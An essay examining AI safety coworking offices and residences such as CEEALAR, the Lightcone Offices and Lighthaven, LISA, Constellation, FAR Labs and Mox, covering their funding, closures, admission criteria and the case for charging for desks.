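Some doubts about the location have persisted. Blackpool is about four hours from London and far from most people who might offer a resident advice or a job. Austin Chen of Manifund, who later opened Mox, liked CEEALAR but complained that it was too far away for people in the Bay Area to visit. CEEALAR's staff replied to a similar complaint that many residents come from countries much further from London or Oxford, so moving to Blackpool brings them closer. This is a good answer for somebody from a country with no AI safety organisations, but less persuasive for a graduate in London, who would give up the chance to meet researchers after work in exchange for cheaper rent. Colbourn thought the lack of distractions would help people concentrate, and isolation might also protect independent thought.

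Weak selection is harder to assess. Colbourn originally thought he could do without detailed applications because he assumed demand would be low. To keep out scammers, he planned to require some history of involvement in EA and references from respected community members. This was sensible, but it would also have favoured people with connections in the community. Colbourn raised the danger of "ideological nepotism", or rewarding people for having the right values and knowing the right ideas. CEEALAR's current policy of welcoming people without credentials fits its stated purpose better, and the short first stay limits the cost of a bad choice.

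Communal living has its own risks. One commenter in 2019 pointed out that if a couple at the hotel broke up, both might stay, whereas in an ordinary shared flat one of them would probably leave. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, preferred EA to become something like a professional association, where people keep work and private life apart. John Maxwell, who had spent time at the hotel, had seen little drama there and doubted that living together was riskier than holding conferences. Staff said in about 2023 that CEEALAR had had fewer serious problems than other, better-known EA projects. This is somewhat reassuring, but the staff are responsible for preventing such problems.

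They were more candid about the staff, writing that most of CEEALAR's serious failures had hurt the people who ran it and that burnout had been a recurring problem. The early history makes this plausible. In 2018, Colbourn was so overwhelmed by interest in the hotel that he missed emails, and as a result missed a meeting arranged for him with a professional communications adviser. He ran CEEALAR unpaid for seven years, nearly full-time at first and part-time after that. In July 2025 he handed over to Ujvari, whose post is paid and full-time, so that he could spend more time campaigning to slow or stop the development of advanced AI. Colbourn still chairs the trustees. A full-time director should relieve some of the pressure on everyone else, but the salary adds to a budget that CEEALAR already had trouble meeting.

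CEEALAR's records were thin for a long time. In late 2019 the EA Hotel could point to three projects it had helped to start and 46 posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, but the number of posts doesn't show how valuable they were. When Renan Araujo asked on Manifund in about 2023 for examples of success and an estimate of the success rate, the staff apologised for their lack of data. Covid and staff turnover had disrupted their work, and they had only recently got back in touch with former residents.

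A reader of the 2025 appeal asked which charities or projects owed their existence to CEEALAR. CEEALAR's best example was ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. The organisers of ML4Good's British project met in Blackpool, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation, with an 18-month grant to run 18 bootcamps. This is an impressive result if it depended on that meeting, and it's the kind of rare success that Colbourn's original argument relied on.

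Every resident now has to complete a survey, CEEALAR's *End of Stay Report*, before leaving. It begins by stating that their answers help to secure funding and that filling it in carefully is one of the best ways to help CEEALAR thrive. Residents who have just lived there cheaply for several months have an obvious reason to give generous answers. CEEALAR also planned to follow up with former residents after six, 12 and 24 months. Those follow-ups should be more informative because CEEALAR can check what people went on to do.

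### From one grant to the next

CEEALAR has never had a secure income. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTRE FOR ENABLING EA LEARNING & RESEARCH* records income of £155,000 in the year to October 2022, £185,000 the next year and £284,000 the year after. Most of the money comes from a few large grants, so a single refusal can threaten the whole project. In 2023 its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, turned it down and left it with less than four months' money. A large grant rescued it in April 2024. Its funders in that financial year included the Survival and Flourishing Fund again, the EA Infrastructure Fund and AI Safety Tactical Opportunities.

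CEEALAR has also depended heavily on its founder. While the hotel was running out of money in 2019, Colbourn revealed that he had bought the building next door for £47,000. Lewis questioned the timing, and Colbourn replied that he had used his own money and hadn't wanted to miss the chance to expand. He later gave the building to CEEALAR, whose capacity has grown by 70% since 2018, though it still needs money to fill the extra rooms.

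In August 2025 the trustees thought they could cover operating costs until the middle of 2026. A few months later CEEALAR and colleagues reported having only enough money for about four months. Higher planned spending might explain much of the difference. CEEALAR had spent about £14,000 a month in 2023–24, but its budget for 2026 was £22,500 a month. Savings that would last seven months at the old rate would last just over four at the new one.

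The building's original nineteenth-century roof was also at risk of collapse. CEEALAR asked for £30,000 to repair it, because paying from savings would bring the organization closer to closing. It put the total funding gap for 2026 at £330,000, or about 90% of its projected budget, but elsewhere in the same appeal it put the full budget at £270,000. On Manifund, it had raised $3,226, including gifts from 2024, toward a goal of $150,000.

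### The plans for 2026

CEEALAR hoped that more structure would make it easier to fund. It planned an AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people, with mentors and expert talks, and two hackathons of one or two weeks each, designed with sponsors. It also offered to host other organisations' programmes, and a commenter from MATS was willing to provide resources for a version in Blackpool. By the end of the year, CEEALAR wanted at least 18 months of runway and a major funder committed for several years.

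Some supporters thought this was a mistake. One argued that there were already plenty of AI safety fellowships, but that people lacked somewhere to work "without constantly performing for funders". This supporter wanted CEEALAR to keep its costs down, admit as many people as possible and accept that some would slack off. Cooper worried that replacing open-ended stays would sacrifice much of what only CEEALAR offered, though he accepted that it might have to do what funders would pay for to survive.

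CEEALAR's staff replied that they would keep the open-ended stays. They thought these suited people who were already doing solid work, while recent graduates and career changers might drift without regular check-ins and a group of peers. They also admitted that funders find it hard to evaluate subsidised housing for self-directed people, whereas a fellowship with a curriculum and measured outcomes gives them something definite to fund. I think they are probably right about funders. But as CEEALAR chooses more people and programmes that funders can easily assess, it does less for the people funders miss.

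CEEALAR outlasted its four months. In April 2026 it was still accepting applications from grantees and patrons, though its application page did not mention the fellowship. In June it was still on the register with the same three trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees CENTRE FOR ENABLING EA LEARNING & RESEARCH*. The four-day hackathon listed for September was much shorter than the ones CEEALAR had planned. CEEALAR must have found more money or spent less than it intended, but it is unclear which. It is also unclear whether the fellowship took place or the roof was repaired.

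## The case against free, open-ended office space: why the Lightcone Offices closed

CEEALAR has nearly closed several times for lack of money. The Lightcone Offices closed in March 2023 even though Lightcone expected its main funder to keep paying. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had come to fear the offices were doing harm, and his colleague Ben Pace had decided that an office was the wrong thing to build.

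Their public explanation, *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, consists mostly of messages they had written to members on the office Slack. Habryka added that he might write a longer retrospective someday. The messages are candid but hasty, and neither man tried to weigh the possible harm against what the offices had achieved.

### Eighteen months in a WeWork

Lightcone first tested whether anybody wanted a shared office. It set one up at WeWork in three weeks, whereas an ordinary lease would have taken longer to sign and committed it for a year or two. The team then spent about a year deciding where to move permanently. They often wanted to be able to leave within two months, so they stayed at WeWork and paid about one and a half times the rent they needed to.

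FAR AI, AI Impacts and a small company called Encultured had their main offices at the Lightcone Offices. Many participants in MATS, then called SERI MATS, came for two and a half months, and individual researchers used the offices too. Lightcone also ran two houses, called Lighthouses, where people visiting the office or attending an event in Berkeley could stay for up to three weeks.

The best record of attendance comes from keycards. Habryka and Pace published graphs of the number of people who used one each week in 2022, which varied a good deal with the season, and of how many days each person came. Habryka thought that counting members' guests would raise the total by 30–50%. He estimated 500 to 600 users in all, including 200 to 300 who came as guests, went to parties or visited outside the period of the graphs. This leaves roughly 300 people with keycards. Many of them must have been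 occasional visitors, because he later put the number with more or less permanent access at a little over 100.

Lightcone had planned to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it had bought. In late January 2023, Pace told members that the office would close by the end of March instead. He had already spoken to the leaders of the three organisations and to 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. They told him of benefits of the office he hadn't known about, and he became more hopeful about building something similar in future. He described the complaints at length in his post, but not these benefits.

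### Why Habryka lost trust

Habryka's argument starts from the idea that an office helps its members do more of whatever they would do anyway. He had supported the offices because he assumed that the EA, rationalist and alignment communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, which would make speeding them up one of the most useful things he could do. By January 2023 he no longer trusted that assumption.

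Suppose an office makes everybody in it 10% more productive. If their work would otherwise do 100 units of good, the office adds 10 units of good, but if it would do 100 units of harm, the office adds 10 units of harm. Somebody who thinks these cases equally likely should expect no net benefit, even before counting rent, food and staff. Habryka wasn't sure that the community was harmful, but by this reasoning he didn't need to be. He thought he would probably return to building for it with new conviction, but until then he couldn't justify the effort.

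The collapse of FTX in November 2022 made Habryka much more doubtful. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors, who was later convicted of defrauding its customers. Its charitable fund had given Lightcone $4 million of the roughly $9.5 million Lightcone received in donations that year. Habryka regarded FTX as an extreme case of habits he saw elsewhere in the community, such as a loose attitude to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by their supposed benefits. He had already written his longest list of doubts in October, before FTX's troubles became public.

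Much of that list is about AI. Habryka thought that people who feared advanced AI had helped to bring it about, partly because their ideas had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also pointed to alignment researchers' role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He guessed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, drawn a lot of money into the industry and perhaps set off a race between Microsoft and Google. He also suspected that many supposed alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the subject look respectable.

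Habryka's most direct complaint about the Berkeley office was that it gave people a new way to rank each other. He thought that Lightcone, Constellation and the money around them had made the community's inner circle matter more, and even he worried about being left out of it. Hardly any of the larger problems happened in the office itself, so to blame it for them, he has to assume that it strengthened the whole community, including the parts that supplied AI companies with staff and ideas.

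He also distrusted his own motives. His surroundings had become more professional and lost some of what he liked about them, and he knew that people in this position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. His reasons could still be right, but he would probably have felt much the same unease whether the community was going astray or just growing up, so his unease alone is weak evidence of harm.

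### What Pace disliked about running an office

Pace shared some of these doubts, but he also had practical complaints that would apply to an office full of people he admired.

One was the prospect of running two sites. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a place, and ideally half, to notice what was going wrong and how its culture was changing. Doing this for the offices as well as the hotel would have taken up a lot of a small team's attention.

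An office also gave Pace little room to experiment, because once Lightcone had promised somebody a desk, its main job was to provide one and not interfere. He could do much more at a workshop to encourage people to start more projects or argue more carefully, since he could change the programme and try again with the next group.

Pace also felt he was getting to know people too late. The MATS participants had two and a half months at the office, but he would rather have spent four days with them at a workshop and then invested more in the few who seemed most promising. CEEALAR's six-week first stay is a much gentler way to address the same problem. Four days is a short time to judge a researcher and would favour people who are quick and sociable, although Pace mainly hoped to find people he could think with.

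Pace's saddest complaint was that members did so little for each other. He thought this was partly because the office was involved only in people's work, not the rest of their lives, but he also felt that most members had no great ambitions for themselves or their neighbours. Exceptions included a series of mathematics talks by Alex Mennen, exercises run by John Wentworth, and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have values. Pace judged a place partly by whether people made art about it, such as songs, stories and in-jokes. Soon after the offices opened, he concluded that nobody was going to commit themselves wholeheartedly to this one.

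This test is demanding, because a researcher who wanted a quiet desk, a good lunch and an occasional conversation could have been very satisfied with the Lightcone Offices without writing a song about them. But if members mostly wanted desks and lunches, they could have got both elsewhere, and it's hard to see why a small team with other projects should have provided them.

Pace's doubts about the wider community were mostly about newcomers. He thought more of them were looking for a well-paid job among pleasant people, and one member told him it was often impossible to tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or just working out what would be rewarded. Pace remembered someone who joined the offices to look for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two of the best-known thinkers in alignment. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they hoped to find, they replied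 that they didn't know much about him, but a colleague used the phrase a lot.

In the comments, Pace said that for most of the time he had thought the offices were worth running, and that he wanted to leave mainly because Lightcone could do something better. Habryka, he said, wanted to separate from the whole community and ask whether Lightcone was improving the world at all. It would be fine for somebody else to take over the office if Pace was right, but bad if Habryka's fears were right.

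### What readers said in reply

The most detailed reply came from a LessWrong commenter who thought Habryka had treated the community too much as a single unit. They argued that an office helps some kinds of work much more than others, and that even if the community did more harm than good overall, it was very unlikely that every project supporting it was harmful. For example, Habryka had listed the danger of training models on the whole internet, and the commenter couldn't see how the office contributed to that. They had the impression that people at the office strongly disapproved of anything that would bring advanced AI sooner.

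Probably the best objection to the argument about multiplying good and harm is that it assumes an office helps everyone equally. If an office mainly houses independent researchers who are trying to prevent a catastrophe, it mainly multiplies their work, whatever the rest of the community does. Some of them may later join an AI company, but they might have done so without the office.

Another reader suggested that Lightcone could have kept the office and chosen its members more carefully. Lightcone replied that it had set out to serve the EA community and didn't think it was entitled to decide on its own who belonged. It had let in many people because the community respected them, even when its own staff did not. Habryka's worry about helping people indiscriminately was therefore partly about Lightcone's own admissions policy, and another operator could choose a different one.

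Readers also asked how an office could produce another FTX. Pace imagined a clever, charming and unscrupulous person gaining a good reputation in the community, getting a desk, recruiting capable colleagues who wanted to do good, and using them for something terrible. The LessWrong commenter replied that Bankman-Fried had gained his standing by being rich. Pace disagreed, because Bankman-Fried had spent years around EA, held ethical views that people there respected, and persuaded well-regarded members to fund him and work for him. Pace thought that Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried in if the offices had existed five years earlier, when he was starting his trading firm Alameda. That seems likely, but he found plenty of recruits without a desk in Berkeley, so it's unclear how much one would have helped him.

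The same commenter complained that the post dealt only with possible harm, which is a poor way to decide whether something is worth doing. They assumed that Lightcone had done a fuller analysis in private. Pace had found benefits through interviews, and some members described their own in the comments. One, who had spent a summer there with MATS, estimated that they learned more than three times as fast as before because they could talk to so many alignment researchers. This is only an impression of their own progress, but Habryka's fears were also based on impressions.

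Another commenter had cut their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, and so thought Habryka and Pace had done an enormous amount of good. Helping to start an AI company may do little harm if advanced AI is fairly likely to go well, but if it is very likely to go badly, even a small push towards it could outweigh a lot of useful papers. People who disagree about these odds can therefore disagree about whether the office should stay open, even after years of seeing its work.

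Several readers wondered whether the offices had done some good, but too little to justify their cost. Pace answered that cost had little to do with the decision, and he expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. He held that "the correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed" and thought the last six months had been worth funding even though Lightcone already expected to move on to something else.

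One commenter replied that the same money could pay for the salaries, lodging and desks of 50 people in Europe who would otherwise not be working on the problem. Pace was unimpressed because he thought people given free money usually produce nothing, or produce whatever looks like what their funder wants. In his view, free offices are worth providing only where good teams are already working and people already have good reasons to do the right things.

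If Pace is right, a cheap residence for unproven people, such as CEEALAR, is a bad idea, because it serves people who don't yet have a team. He could defend the spending and still want to stop because a free office depends on the health of the community around it, and he thought this community was getting worse.

### FAR Labs takes over

The closure took very little office space away from AI safety. Another commenter understood that the organisations at Lightcone had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funding. This fits the public record reasonably well. Open Philanthropy, then Lightcone's largest funder, recommended a $280,000 grant to FAR AI for FAR Labs. By the end of the year AI Impacts was working there too, so at least two of Lightcone's three main tenants were sharing an office again within nine months.

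FAR AI did not share Habryka's reservations about speed. It wanted to "incubate and accelerate" young organisations and research agendas, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*. But it changed some of what had worried him and Pace. It opened the office for people working on AI safety and related issues, whereas Lightcone had admitted longtermists of all kinds. FAR AI also wanted members' payments to cover the whole cost eventually, although the office broke even or made a slight loss in its first months.

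If the Lightcone Offices were harmful, closing them can't have prevented much of the harm, because most of the same people were soon doing the same work in another building. Habryka may still have been right to stop, since he was responsible for what Lightcone did, not for what FAR AI did. But the clearest effect of the closure was to free a small team to build something else, as Pace had wanted.

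### Habryka's doubts after the closure

Habryka still had doubts after closing the offices. In September 2023 he published *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad*, a dialogue with a friend called kave. He warned readers to treat it as a chat in which he was blurting things out, and said his thinking had changed a lot since the closure. But he still had a "deep sense" that the community would make the world a lot worse.

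He would have liked to ignore the community and improve the world directly, but he builds things for other people to use. LessWrong was no use without people to write for it, and he also needed people to hire and think with. If most of his effect on the world came from strengthening the community, and the community was harmful, he thought he should "just go home or something".

Kave thought this was too pessimistic. He argued that a community consists of what its members do, so Habryka could improve it by building something good. Habryka also had considerable influence on LessWrong, where he could write, recruit writers, moderate, and design features that encouraged better discussion. Habryka replied that none of this would stop the site from becoming a source of recruits for AI companies, or have helped anyone notice FTX earlier. Kave answered that Habryka should worry about supplying recruits,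 but shouldn't reject a plan just because it wouldn't also have helped with FTX.

They came closest to agreeing about work that is hard to misuse. Habryka felt more hopeful about clear explanations of the risk from AI and facts that anyone could check, because a company or a bad leader would struggle to use them for other purposes. Office space is much easier to misuse because its usefulness depends more on who uses it.

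At least some of this worry remains at Lightcone. In another LessWrong discussion, a member of its team estimated that more than half of the field, weighted by talent, now works at the leading AI companies. The team member thought this was distorting everyone's sense of how hard alignment is, and was inclined to think that "maybe we should have conquered less".

### Lighthaven

Lightcone had bought the Rose Garden Inn with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of work on AI risk. The hotel had about 20,000 square feet indoors, another 10,000 outdoors, and extensive mould and water damage. After the renovation, Lightcone announced that the seven-building campus, now called Lighthaven, was open for bookings. It has bedrooms, gardens, a gym, and rooms for talks and workshops. Guests have been enthusiastic, and one described it as a cross between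 a very good house party and Disneyland.

Retreats and conferences initially paid about $100 to $250 per person per day, and parties $25 to $75. Lightcone tries to set a price halfway between its costs and what the venue is worth to the customer. If an event would cost Lightcone $10,000 to host, and the organisers would pay up to $30,000 before going elsewhere, the price would be $20,000. Projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world can get large discounts or use the campus for free.

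In early 2025 a LessWrong reader asked the obvious question. If the offices might have been harmful, why was Lightcone now putting so much into what looked like a more luxurious version of them? Habryka replied that the two were very different:

- Lighthaven mostly charges. Habryka thought that this made people's behaviour much less "weird and sycophantic", and he now prefers to charge wherever possible, even if some worthwhile arrangements never happen as a result.
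- It mostly hosts programmes. Only 10 to 20 people use it permanently, including Lightcone's own staff, and Habryka feels good about supporting all of them. He would have felt conflicted, and probably thought it harmful, to do the same for everyone at the old offices.
- It is more selective about whom it supports, but also less closed, because large events bring in people from neighbouring communities.

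Pace added that the team had come to regret the community it first invested in, but had not concluded that physical meeting places were unimportant.

The small permanent group is the most convincing part of Habryka's explanation. It's much easier to know and vouch for 20 people than for more than 100, and a badly chosen event lasts only a weekend. Lightcone has also become more cautious about growth. When it opened the campus, it expected the number of people working there to rise and hoped for a "bustling community", but by 2025 Habryka expected the permanent group to grow very slowly.

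The argument for charging is also sensible, since people who pay for a room have less reason to flatter its owner. But Lightcone badly needed the money too, and would probably have rented out space even if it had learned nothing from the free offices. In *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (2023), Habryka estimated that interest and upkeep on the hotel would cost about $1.7 million over the next year. FTX's creditors might demand up to $4 million, and he thought Lightcone morally owed them about $1.5 million. If Lightcone couldn't raise enough, it would have to rent out the hotel more.

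Charging also makes it harder to be selective, since a venue that rents to most customers can't claim to have chosen them all. In a comment on the announcement, a member of Lightcone's staff said they were mostly happy to trade with anyone, whatever their views, and that agreement mainly affected whom Lightcone subsidised. One critic has since objected that Lighthaven hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a speaker. Habryka had listed OpenAI's founding among the harms his community had helped to cause. Still, a weekend booking is a much smaller favour than a free desk, and the fee helps to pay for other things.

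Some of the events resemble the festival of workshops and retreats that Pace had wanted. LessOnline, a yearly gathering for bloggers and their readers, attracted more than 600 people in 2025. That November, 41 writers paid to attend Inkhaven, a month-long programme in which everyone had to publish a post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and their posts received nearly twice as many votes on average as the rest, though this is only a rough measure of popularity because LessWrong's score gives some readers' votes more weight. The old offices kept keycard records of who came in but had no comparable record of what people did there.

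In November 2025 Habryka published a staff memo, *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out*, based partly on his experience of deciding who could use the offices. He advised his staff to find out early whether somebody suits a group and, if not, to tell them before they settle in. Leaving early does the person less harm, but he was mainly concerned about the group, because in his experience a group's bitterest enemies are former members who had made it their home before being asked to leave.

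Commenters were doubtful. One had seen communities break up because their leaders fell out, not because they had kept the wrong people, and warned that too much selection leads to sameness, resentment and cults. Another argued that the future enemies on Habryka's list would have been hard to tell apart from good members at the start. Habryka thought the difference was usually quite obvious, and pointed to LessWrong's public moderation record. The commenter found that most of it concerned plainly bad writing, which is very little help in predicting who will turn hostile years later. The commenter seems to be right, because early checks can identify people who can't do the work, but not the charming and capable person in Pace's story about the next FTX.

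Lighthaven had bookings for 41 of 52 weekends over one recent year. In 2025 it took in about $3.2 million and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest. Donations cover the rest, and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* puts the previous year's support at around $500,000, for more than 35 programmes and large events. At the end of 2025, Habryka guessed that about 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area that year had taken place at Lighthaven events, though this would be very hard to check.

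Habryka has recovered some of his conviction, but Lightcone's finances are less secure than when it offered free office space. Open Philanthropy no longer funds it, and most of its donations come from individuals. In December 2025, Habryka warned that Lightcone would probably shut down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than about $1.4 million. Its fundraising page has since shown $1,457,155 towards a $2 million goal, and in January 2026 Lightcone was advertising for someone to help run the campus.

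## Who gets a desk, and whether it should be free

Many of Habryka and Pace's complaints about the Lightcone Offices were about the members, whom Lightcone itself had chosen. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Pace explained that people could get a desk because Lightcone's staff respected their work on existential risk, or because they or their organisation was in good standing in the EA and longtermist community. Lightcone also tried to keep out anyone who would repel many other members, and anyone it thought had broken an important norm, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault.

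### How reputation took over at Lightcone

By January 2023, Pace thought that good standing had been the main factor in his choices for a year. As far as he knew, a growing share of the people in good standing had done no great work, and he didn't believe they had come because they cared about ethics.

This is understandable, because Lightcone's staff had to read somebody's work and form an opinion before they could respect it, and a small team can only do that for so many applicants. Standing is much easier to see. Pace's examples of standing were widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and running an organisation that had "caused a lot to happen". Standing also covered anyone who worked for a respected organisation, so one favourable opinion of an employer could admit several people.

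Pace had also thought this was the right way to choose, since the offices were meant to serve the EA community. He made a special effort to welcome people from poorly connected places, such as the first EA from some country, even when he wasn't excited about them. But an operator that defers to a community's opinion of its members will also repeat the community's mistakes, and by the time Pace wrote, one of the two funders on his list had collapsed in a fraud.

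Habryka regretted giving in to strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of Lightcone's offices. He called this "probably a terrible mistake" because it had worsened the competition for status around the offices.

Operators can't ignore this problem completely, because one frightening member may drive away several good researchers. But Pace's description grouped people who lacked basic social skills with people who had lied or committed assault. A liar can do colleagues much more harm than someone who talks too long at lunch, which is a nuisance they can avoid by sitting elsewhere.

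Excluding awkward people also made reputation matter even more. Whether applicants were in good standing and whether members would find them repellent both depended on what other people thought of them. An unpopular person with good ideas could get in only if Lightcone's staff respected their work, and by the end fewer decisions depended on that respect.

### What the other offices ask for

LISA examines applicants' research more closely. Fox and colleagues wrote that most long-term desks would go to people with a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and that LISA would ask MATS mentors, PhD supervisors and employers for their opinions. It also looks for humility, curiosity, agreement with its mission and "cultural fit". A supervisor has read the applicant's work, so LISA should learn more from a good reference than from general reputation. A reference can also help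 someone who has published very little, if they have worked with someone whose opinion LISA trusts.

An advisory board made up of leaders of LISA-based organisations helps judge applications. Its members know the field, which is useful because LISA's own staff can't be experts in every kind of research. They also share the office with whoever gets in, so they have a good reason to choose well.

However, their interests aren't the same as LISA's. If a new group applies that works on the same problem as a board member, that member's organisation might gain from having knowledgeable neighbours, but it would also have a new rival for grants, staff and private offices. A board member might also favour an applicant they hoped to hire, or be less keen on one who had publicly criticised their work.

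LISA would struggle to overrule them, because it set up the board partly to keep its member organisations happy. The people who advise on admissions are therefore the ones whose departure would hurt LISA most. Grant panels have the same problem, and they usually ask members to leave the room when a friend or competitor comes up. Fox and colleagues didn't mention a rule like this, though LISA could easily adopt one.

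LISA accepts whole organisations as well as individual members, visitors and affiliates. Under its *Membership overview*, an organisation's staff can reserve desks directly, so LISA relies on the organisation to hire sensible people. LISA can also withdraw anyone's membership at its "complete discretion", including that of a single employee or somebody on a visiting programme. This power is useful when one person is making everyone else miserable, but an independent researcher who had fallen out with a large tenant might want to know in advance what the grounds for removal are.

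Constellation's current rule is the closest to Lightcone's. Its *Programs* page offers continuing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits its mission and who would benefit from working near the others. This is awkward for outsiders, because a desk at Constellation is one of the best ways to join that network.

Short visits and fellowships are the way around this. Constellation offers short visits to people in AI safety and security, and to experienced professionals from other industries who want to contribute. In a 2025 call for visiting fellows, Constellation wanted people who hadn't spent much time in its office. The application took 20 to 45 minutes, but the ideal candidate would already have funding, and either a mentor or enough experience to direct their own work.

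Constellation also searches for people. When it advertised for a *Program Manager, Hosting*, it wanted somebody who could find promising visitors through direct outreach, important organisations and community networks, and who could judge "technical depth and research quality". More recently, it advertised for a coordinator, a role the job site listed as entry-level, to help assess membership applications on "fit and theory of change". A theory of change explains how a piece of work is supposed to lead to a good result, in this case safer AI.

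Asking applicants for their theory of change is sensible, and Lightcone might have made fewer admissions that Pace regretted if it had asked more often. But a plausible theory of change is much easier to write than a good paper, especially for someone who knows what people in the community like to hear.

FAR Labs has a simpler rule. When it invited applications in 2023, it required members to be actively working on AI safety, whether technical or governance, or on something related, such as field-building, advocacy or fundraising. It preferred organisations and hoped to add one to three, and perhaps a handful of independent researchers. FAR.AI now invites people and organisations "committed to advancing trustworthy & secure AI". Anyone can check whether an applicant works on AI safety without asking how well connected they are. But FAR Labs is small, so it may still have to choose among applicants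 who all qualify.

Mox, the San Francisco hub, has the broadest admission criteria. It looks for people who expect AI to transform the world, have a definite idea of what a good outcome would be, and are working on something that could plausibly help. Its private offices have housed an animal welfare group and a company building what Mox calls a preschool for robots. Someone with an unfashionable approach to AI safety should find it easier to get into Mox than Constellation, but may have fewer neighbours who understand their work.

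### Choosing for the conversation

A researcher who had worked at the Lightcone Offices since shortly after they opened thought an office should choose its members quite differently. They posted the advice they had given to somebody who might open another one:

- Most members should want to understand agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, and not merely to prevent a disaster. The researcher had noticed that the most curious people in alignment tended to have this interest.
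- Most should be working hard to improve themselves or to help others improve.
- Very few should work mainly on strategy, forecasting or field-building.
- Members should pay for their desks, even if grants cover much of the cost.

By "most" the researcher meant at least 60 to 70%, for each trait separately. In an office of 50 people where 60% had each trait, at least ten people would have both and as many as 20 might have neither, so an office can follow the rule and still admit many people who don't fit. The rule is meant to influence what members talk about when nobody has chosen a subject, and a clear majority is enough for that.

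The researcher's most useful suggestion was that an operator should be able to think of competent, high-status people who wouldn't meet the office's criteria. Otherwise the office is probably selecting for status. Good standing at Lightcone obviously fails this check. FAR Labs does better, because a famous machine learning professor who doesn't work on safety wouldn't qualify for a desk. Rejection should also hurt less from an office that plainly selects for something other than status than from one that claims to want the best people.

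The limit on strategists is also meant to affect what people talk about. Nearly everybody in AI safety has an opinion about when advanced AI will arrive, but very few can help with a half-finished proof, so when strategists and technical researchers talk together, they tend to drift towards the subject everyone can discuss. Even if strategists make up only a tenth of an office, nearly half the lunch tables will have at least one if people sit at random in groups of six. The researcher thought that conversation at Lightcone turned to such subjects far too often. Limiting strategists would only partly solve this, because technical researchers also enjoy arguing about when advanced AI will arrive.

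One reader strongly disagreed with the advice because it could lock the field into one approach. Nobody knows yet which approach to AI safety will work, so it would be a serious mistake for every office to follow the advice. Another reader took it as advice for one office, possibly a small one, and was happy for a single hub to concentrate on agents. That seems reasonable in Berkeley, where someone who didn't fit could apply elsewhere. It would have been a bad plan for LISA, whose founders said no other office in London was only for people in AI safety.

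The second reader would accept a specialised office where 10 to 20% of members were strategists, but not one without any. Technical researchers need somebody to ask how their results would reduce the risk. Otherwise they may miss a better approach, or never notice that their work is useless. The reader also thought the field had too little strategy work, and would have liked some offices where 70% of people did it. These positions are closer than they look, because if a tenth of members are strategists, a technical researcher who wants to talk to one can find one at lunch most days.

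A bigger difficulty is that applicants can pretend to be curious about agents once they know an office wants people who are. A more valuable desk gives them more reason to pretend, which is partly why the researcher also wanted people to pay.

### How a free desk becomes a prize

Suppose an office has 100 desks and offers them for free, along with lunch and dinner. 300 people might ask for one, including some who would only come twice a month, and the operator would have to choose which 200 to turn down. Since the office exists to support good work, the obvious way is to pick whoever seems best.

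A desk then shows that some well-informed people think highly of the person using it. If funders and employers start to notice, even people who would rather work at home, and who aren't especially vain, have a reason to apply. As more of them do, the operator has to refuse more people, which makes getting in more impressive still.

Guests cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because the operator has to decide whose friends are welcome. The researcher from Lightcone thought that turning people away had contributed to the status contests that burned out Lightcone's staff. They suggested letting members bring anyone they liked, but charging for guests beyond a small allowance. Staff would then have to disappoint far fewer people.

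Now suppose the office charges $450 a month, which is what Mox asks for a shared desk on a three-month plan. If only 130 people still want a desk, the operator has to refuse 30 instead of 200. The other 170 have decided that a desk isn't worth the money. Nobody can infer much about their ability from that, because they might be excellent researchers who prefer to work in cafés.

These numbers are invented, and a real price might deter far fewer people. If grants covered nearly all of it, the queue would hardly shrink. But the price doesn't have to reduce applicants to exactly the number of desks to be useful, because staff have one fewer person to judge each time an applicant drops out voluntarily.

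Hubs that charge for desks still select their members. LISA assesses research, FAR Labs requires relevant work, and Mox says it curates its membership. Charging makes membership less of an honour and means that far fewer people are refused, but those who are may mind more. Someone who is one of only 30 people turned down, rather than one of 200, can't blame the shortage of desks as easily and will probably take it personally.

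Charging for desks also helps the operator tell whether the office is useful. A free office may be full because it is useful or just because it is free, whereas people who pay every month presumably find it useful. Austin wrote in *Fundraising for Mox coworking and events in SF* that Mox charged subsidised rates "to ground the value we provide". Habryka reached a similar view about flattery, and Lighthaven now mostly charges.

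An operator who needs the money may stop being selective about clients. Austin warned that if Mox couldn't raise donations, it would favor clients who could pay well over those who shared its aims. At the start of 2026, Mox was taking in about $100,000 a month and spending about $130,000, and donations covered the difference. It wanted to keep choosing tenants for its private offices by fit rather than by who would pay the most, which it can probably do only while someone else covers part of the rent.

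Mox's discount is a neat compromise. Teams whose work fits its mission can get 20% off a private office, so a room for four costs them $4,000 a month instead of $5,000. Mox still has to judge their work, but if it wrongly denies a team the discount, the team can still move in and pay $250 more per person each month.

### People who can't pay

The hubs' terms vary a good deal:

| Hub | Long-term desk | Free access |
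|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | Free | Not limited to short visits |
| LISA | Varies with the member's circumstances | A limited number of short visits |
| Constellation | Price not stated | Visiting fellowships of 3–6 months |
| FAR Labs | Priced to cover running costs | Visits of up to four weeks |
| Mox | $450–$995 a month, or more for a private office | Two days a month for staff of partner organisations, plus members' guest passes |

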